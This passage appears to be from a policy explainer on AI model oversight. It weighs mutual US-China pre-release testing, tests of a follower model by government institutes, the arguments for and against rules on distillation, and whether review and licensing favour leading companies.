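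A mutual review, in which the United States and China each test the other's strongest models before release, would cover both leaders and followers. The obvious obstacle is copying, since neither country would want to give its rival early access to a model when 10,000 transcripts may be enough to learn from it. The reviewers could instead send their tests to the developer and watch it run them, seeing the scores and only a few of the answers. The developer could then train on the questions, so the reviewers would need new ones each time. This might work for one narrow question that both governments have reason to want answered honestly, such as whether a model can break into a network without help.

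The tests of Kimi K3 by the British and US institutes show that governments can also study a follower's model together without its developer's government taking part. Tests on a released model come too late to delay its release, but defenders can still use the results to learn what capabilities attackers now have.

### The case against regulating distillation

Nathan Lambert, the researcher who writes Interconnects, warns against rules broad enough to cover ordinary research. Many developers train on text that another model wrote, often without knowing which one, so it can be hard to tell who has copied whom. If a finding of copying could put a company on a sanctions list, a cautious developer would avoid all such data, and so might universities that publish open models. NSTM-4 and H.R. 8283 both recognise that distillation has legitimate uses, but the bill largely lets the owners of closed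 models decide which uses are legitimate.

A narrower rule could avoid most of this damage by applying only to those who use fake identities or stolen credentials, or who deliberately get around a block. Ordinary breaches of contract would be left to the courts. The rule would still cover most of the campaigns that Anthropic describes. It would be harder to apply to purchases of old conversations, but so would a broad rule.

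The investor Garry Tan and the entrepreneur Suhail Doshi go further than Lambert, arguing that preventing distillation is futile or undesirable. The best evidence that it is futile is that open-weight models approached Mythos Preview within months, apparently without distilling it. But a policy can be useful without stopping all copying, since a few extra weeks can matter to defenders who are still making repairs. Whether prevention is undesirable depends on which skills are being copied. Cheap copies of a model that writes good spreadsheets benefit many people, but it is much harder to see who benefits from a quick copy of a model's ability to break into hospitals, apart from defenders who can't get the original.

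Another criticism is that review protects companies that are already ahead. Lyons warns that licensing can become a "competitive moat". Secret criteria make the problem worse, because a new company without security clearances or contacts in Washington may not know what the review requires. Early access could have a similar effect, since the 20 or so companies that got GPT-5.6 first also got a head start on their competitors. RANE adds that limits on US releases could shift foreign sales to Chinese rivals.

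The evidence that these policies favour leading companies is mixed. The 2026 restrictions fell on Anthropic and OpenAI, both established companies, and kept them from selling their best models for a time. A rule that applies only above a high level of hacking skill also spares most small developers. Rules against distillation more clearly favour the leaders, because they protect those companies from cheaper competitors whether or not the copied skill is dangerous. To keep safety separate from commercial protection, a government could reserve its strictest penalties for copying the skills that made reviewers hold a model back.
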